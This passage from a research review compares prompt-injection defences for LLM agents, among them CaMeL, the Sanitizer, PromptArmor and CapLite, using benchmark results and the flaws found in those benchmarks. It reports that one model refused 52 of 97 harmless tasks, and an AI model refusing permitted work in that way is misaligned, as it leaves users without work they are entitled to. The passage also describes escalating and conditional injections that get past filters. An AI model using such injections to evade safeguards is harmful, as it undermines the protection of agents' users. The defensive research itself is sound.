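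CaMeL's score of zero probably understates what its design can do. A good planner could foresee some of these surprises. A website may email a one-time password during login, for example, and the planner could write a branch for that, as Foerster and colleagues' planner did for cookie notices. The researchers also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so a design that asks the user about a blocked call gets no credit for it. But a planner that can't read a page can't follow an unexpected instruction on it, even a helpful one. PACE, which checks calls without fixing a plan, lost less than three points on AgentDyn, though with other models. That suggests that planning early reduces completion of these tasks more than checking calls does.

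### The case for a simple filter

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that CaMeL's extra machinery seems hard to justify if a filter stops as many attacks and completes more tasks. The filter they tested, the Sanitizer, let through none of AgentDojo's attacks. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it cut attack success from 56% to zero without reducing utility. They also tried a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private information from the arguments of tool calls. It was less useful, and adding it to the Sanitizer lowered utility from 74% to 58%.

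The same researchers also found faults in the benchmarks that weaken the evidence for their own filter. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite text that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could succeed. One Slack task counts as failed if the recipient gets two messages, even if one is correct. Repairing such faults raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

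Agent Security Bench is more seriously flawed because it adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%. An agent could also get a perfect utility score by calling every tool it had.

To test the Sanitizer, the team built an attack that escalates whenever a simpler version fails. It first uses a standard injection, then one disguised as routine metadata, and finally has a model revise the injection over ten rounds with knowledge of the defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the attack succeeded 30% of the time against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter that uses a model to find and remove injections. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AutoDojo* that optimised injections got past most of the defences that had stopped standard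 ones.

So the filter matches CaMeL only against attacks that a filter can detect. CaMeL also limits what the agent can do after an injection has succeeded, but a benchmark full of obvious injections can't measure that advantage. Ma and colleagues found that two detection filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced utility by a quarter to a half on every model they tested. Progent reduced it by at most 7 points in the same tests, while CaMeL had the largest loss on four of the five models. The Sanitizer probably does better than the detectors because it rewrites a suspicious result instead of discarding it.

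A comparison on a recent model makes the choice less clear. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) started with 40 attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks. Without a defence, GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all of them and completed every task. The researchers then had another model rewrite the cases so that each injection applied only under some condition, concerned the subject of the user's task, and changed what the agent wrote or sent without adding a tool call. They ran each case once.

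| Defence, with GPT-5.6 Luna | Attack success on rewritten cases | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 7.5% | 40% |

The rewritten attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in 17.5% of cases and against MELON in 20%, a difference of one case. CaMeL's two-case lead over PromptArmor could be chance, but the gap in completed tasks is far too large to be. PromptArmor completed 90% of the tasks with the same model, so they weren't too hard for the model.

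The pattern was similar on GPT-4o mini, where CaMeL completed 32.5% of tasks with 5% attack success, and PromptArmor completed 75% with 12.5% attack success. On these figures, PromptArmor is the better choice for an agent that can't do much harm. But Chang and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to either defence. PromptArmor's result against the escalating attack suggests that its protection would have weakened much more if they had.

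### Which losses a better planner can remove

The table compares CaMeL with an undefended agent, without an attack unless stated. An asterisk marks a row that isn't comparable with any other.

| Model | Tasks | Undefended | CaMeL | Points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3* | AgentDojo, under attack | 84% | 77% | 7 | CaMeL's designers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues |
| GPT-4o* | AgentDojo, runs by two teams | 83.0% | 53.6% | 29.4 | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
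| Average of 15 open models | AgentDojo | 59.4% | 24.9% | 34.5 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo | 81.4% | 53.6% | 27.8 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo | 90.7% | 42.3% | 48.4 | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo for several agents, no policies | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo for several agents, no policies | 76.3% | 42.3% | 34.0 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
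| GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo for several agents, no policies | 86.6% | 73.2% | 13.4 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5* | The same, without refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 6.7 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-4o* | AgentDyn | 53.3% | 0% | 53.3 | Li and colleagues |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5 removed two thirds of the loss with no change to the design, so much of the loss came from weak planning. Fable 5 is harder to judge. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its row covers only the other 45. The loss on those was three tasks.

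Better models don't always lose fewer points. On AssetOpsBench, an industrial maintenance benchmark, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21, although they started with almost the same score.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Checking values causes a further loss. These checks lowered FIDES's score by about 17 points with o1, and a similar drop would roughly double GPT-5.5's loss.

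An experiment with CapLite separates the two kinds of loss more directly. On eight of the models, agents completed 47.2% of tasks with no defence and 25.6% with CapLite. When CapLite ran without the mediator, which enforces the rule about values, agents completed 31.2% of tasks, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The rule therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gap. Letting the planner add calls after reading the data recovered only 2 percentage points and let 53 attacks through. Most of the remaining loss came from the models' planning and from CapLite's lack of loops and branches. In 43% of the failed runs, the plan contained the wrong calls or omitted a necessary one.

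Even a perfect planner can't pay a genuine invoice if a rule blocks the account number on it as untrusted. The agent can interrupt the user to ask for confirmation instead of failing the task, but benchmarks often don't give credit for this. In one of CapLite's failures, the user wanted a message sent to a Slack channel whose name appeared only in a tool result. The agent asked a question that nobody answered, so the run counted as a failure. CapLite finished the task when a simulated user confirmed once. Such questions were the main cause of about 8% of its failures.

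### Work for developers

Benchmark scores for CaMeL usually don't measure the labour it requires. Xu and colleagues, for example, used the policies that CaMeL's designers had already written for each AgentDojo application. A company with its own tools would have to write its own policies and output formats. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out policies partly because any choice among the many possible rules would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results.

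CapLite replaces some of this work with simple rules based on the verbs in a tool's name and description. It treats "get" and "search" as read-only and "send" and "pay" as changing something, and it refuses any tool it can't classify. To check this, Xu and colleagues had a model label the same tools independently. Its labels matched CapLite's for all 74 tools and for 57 of the 79 arguments of tools that change something. CapLite was stricter on 5 arguments and looser on 17, mostly dates and times, so an injection could still move an appointment.

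These rules depend on tools having clear names. A company would have to classify a tool called `sync_records` by hand, and no tool description includes which employees may read a contract. The Sanitizer needs much less preparation, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues used one prompt for every model and benchmark. A small company may therefore choose the Sanitizer even though its protection is weaker.
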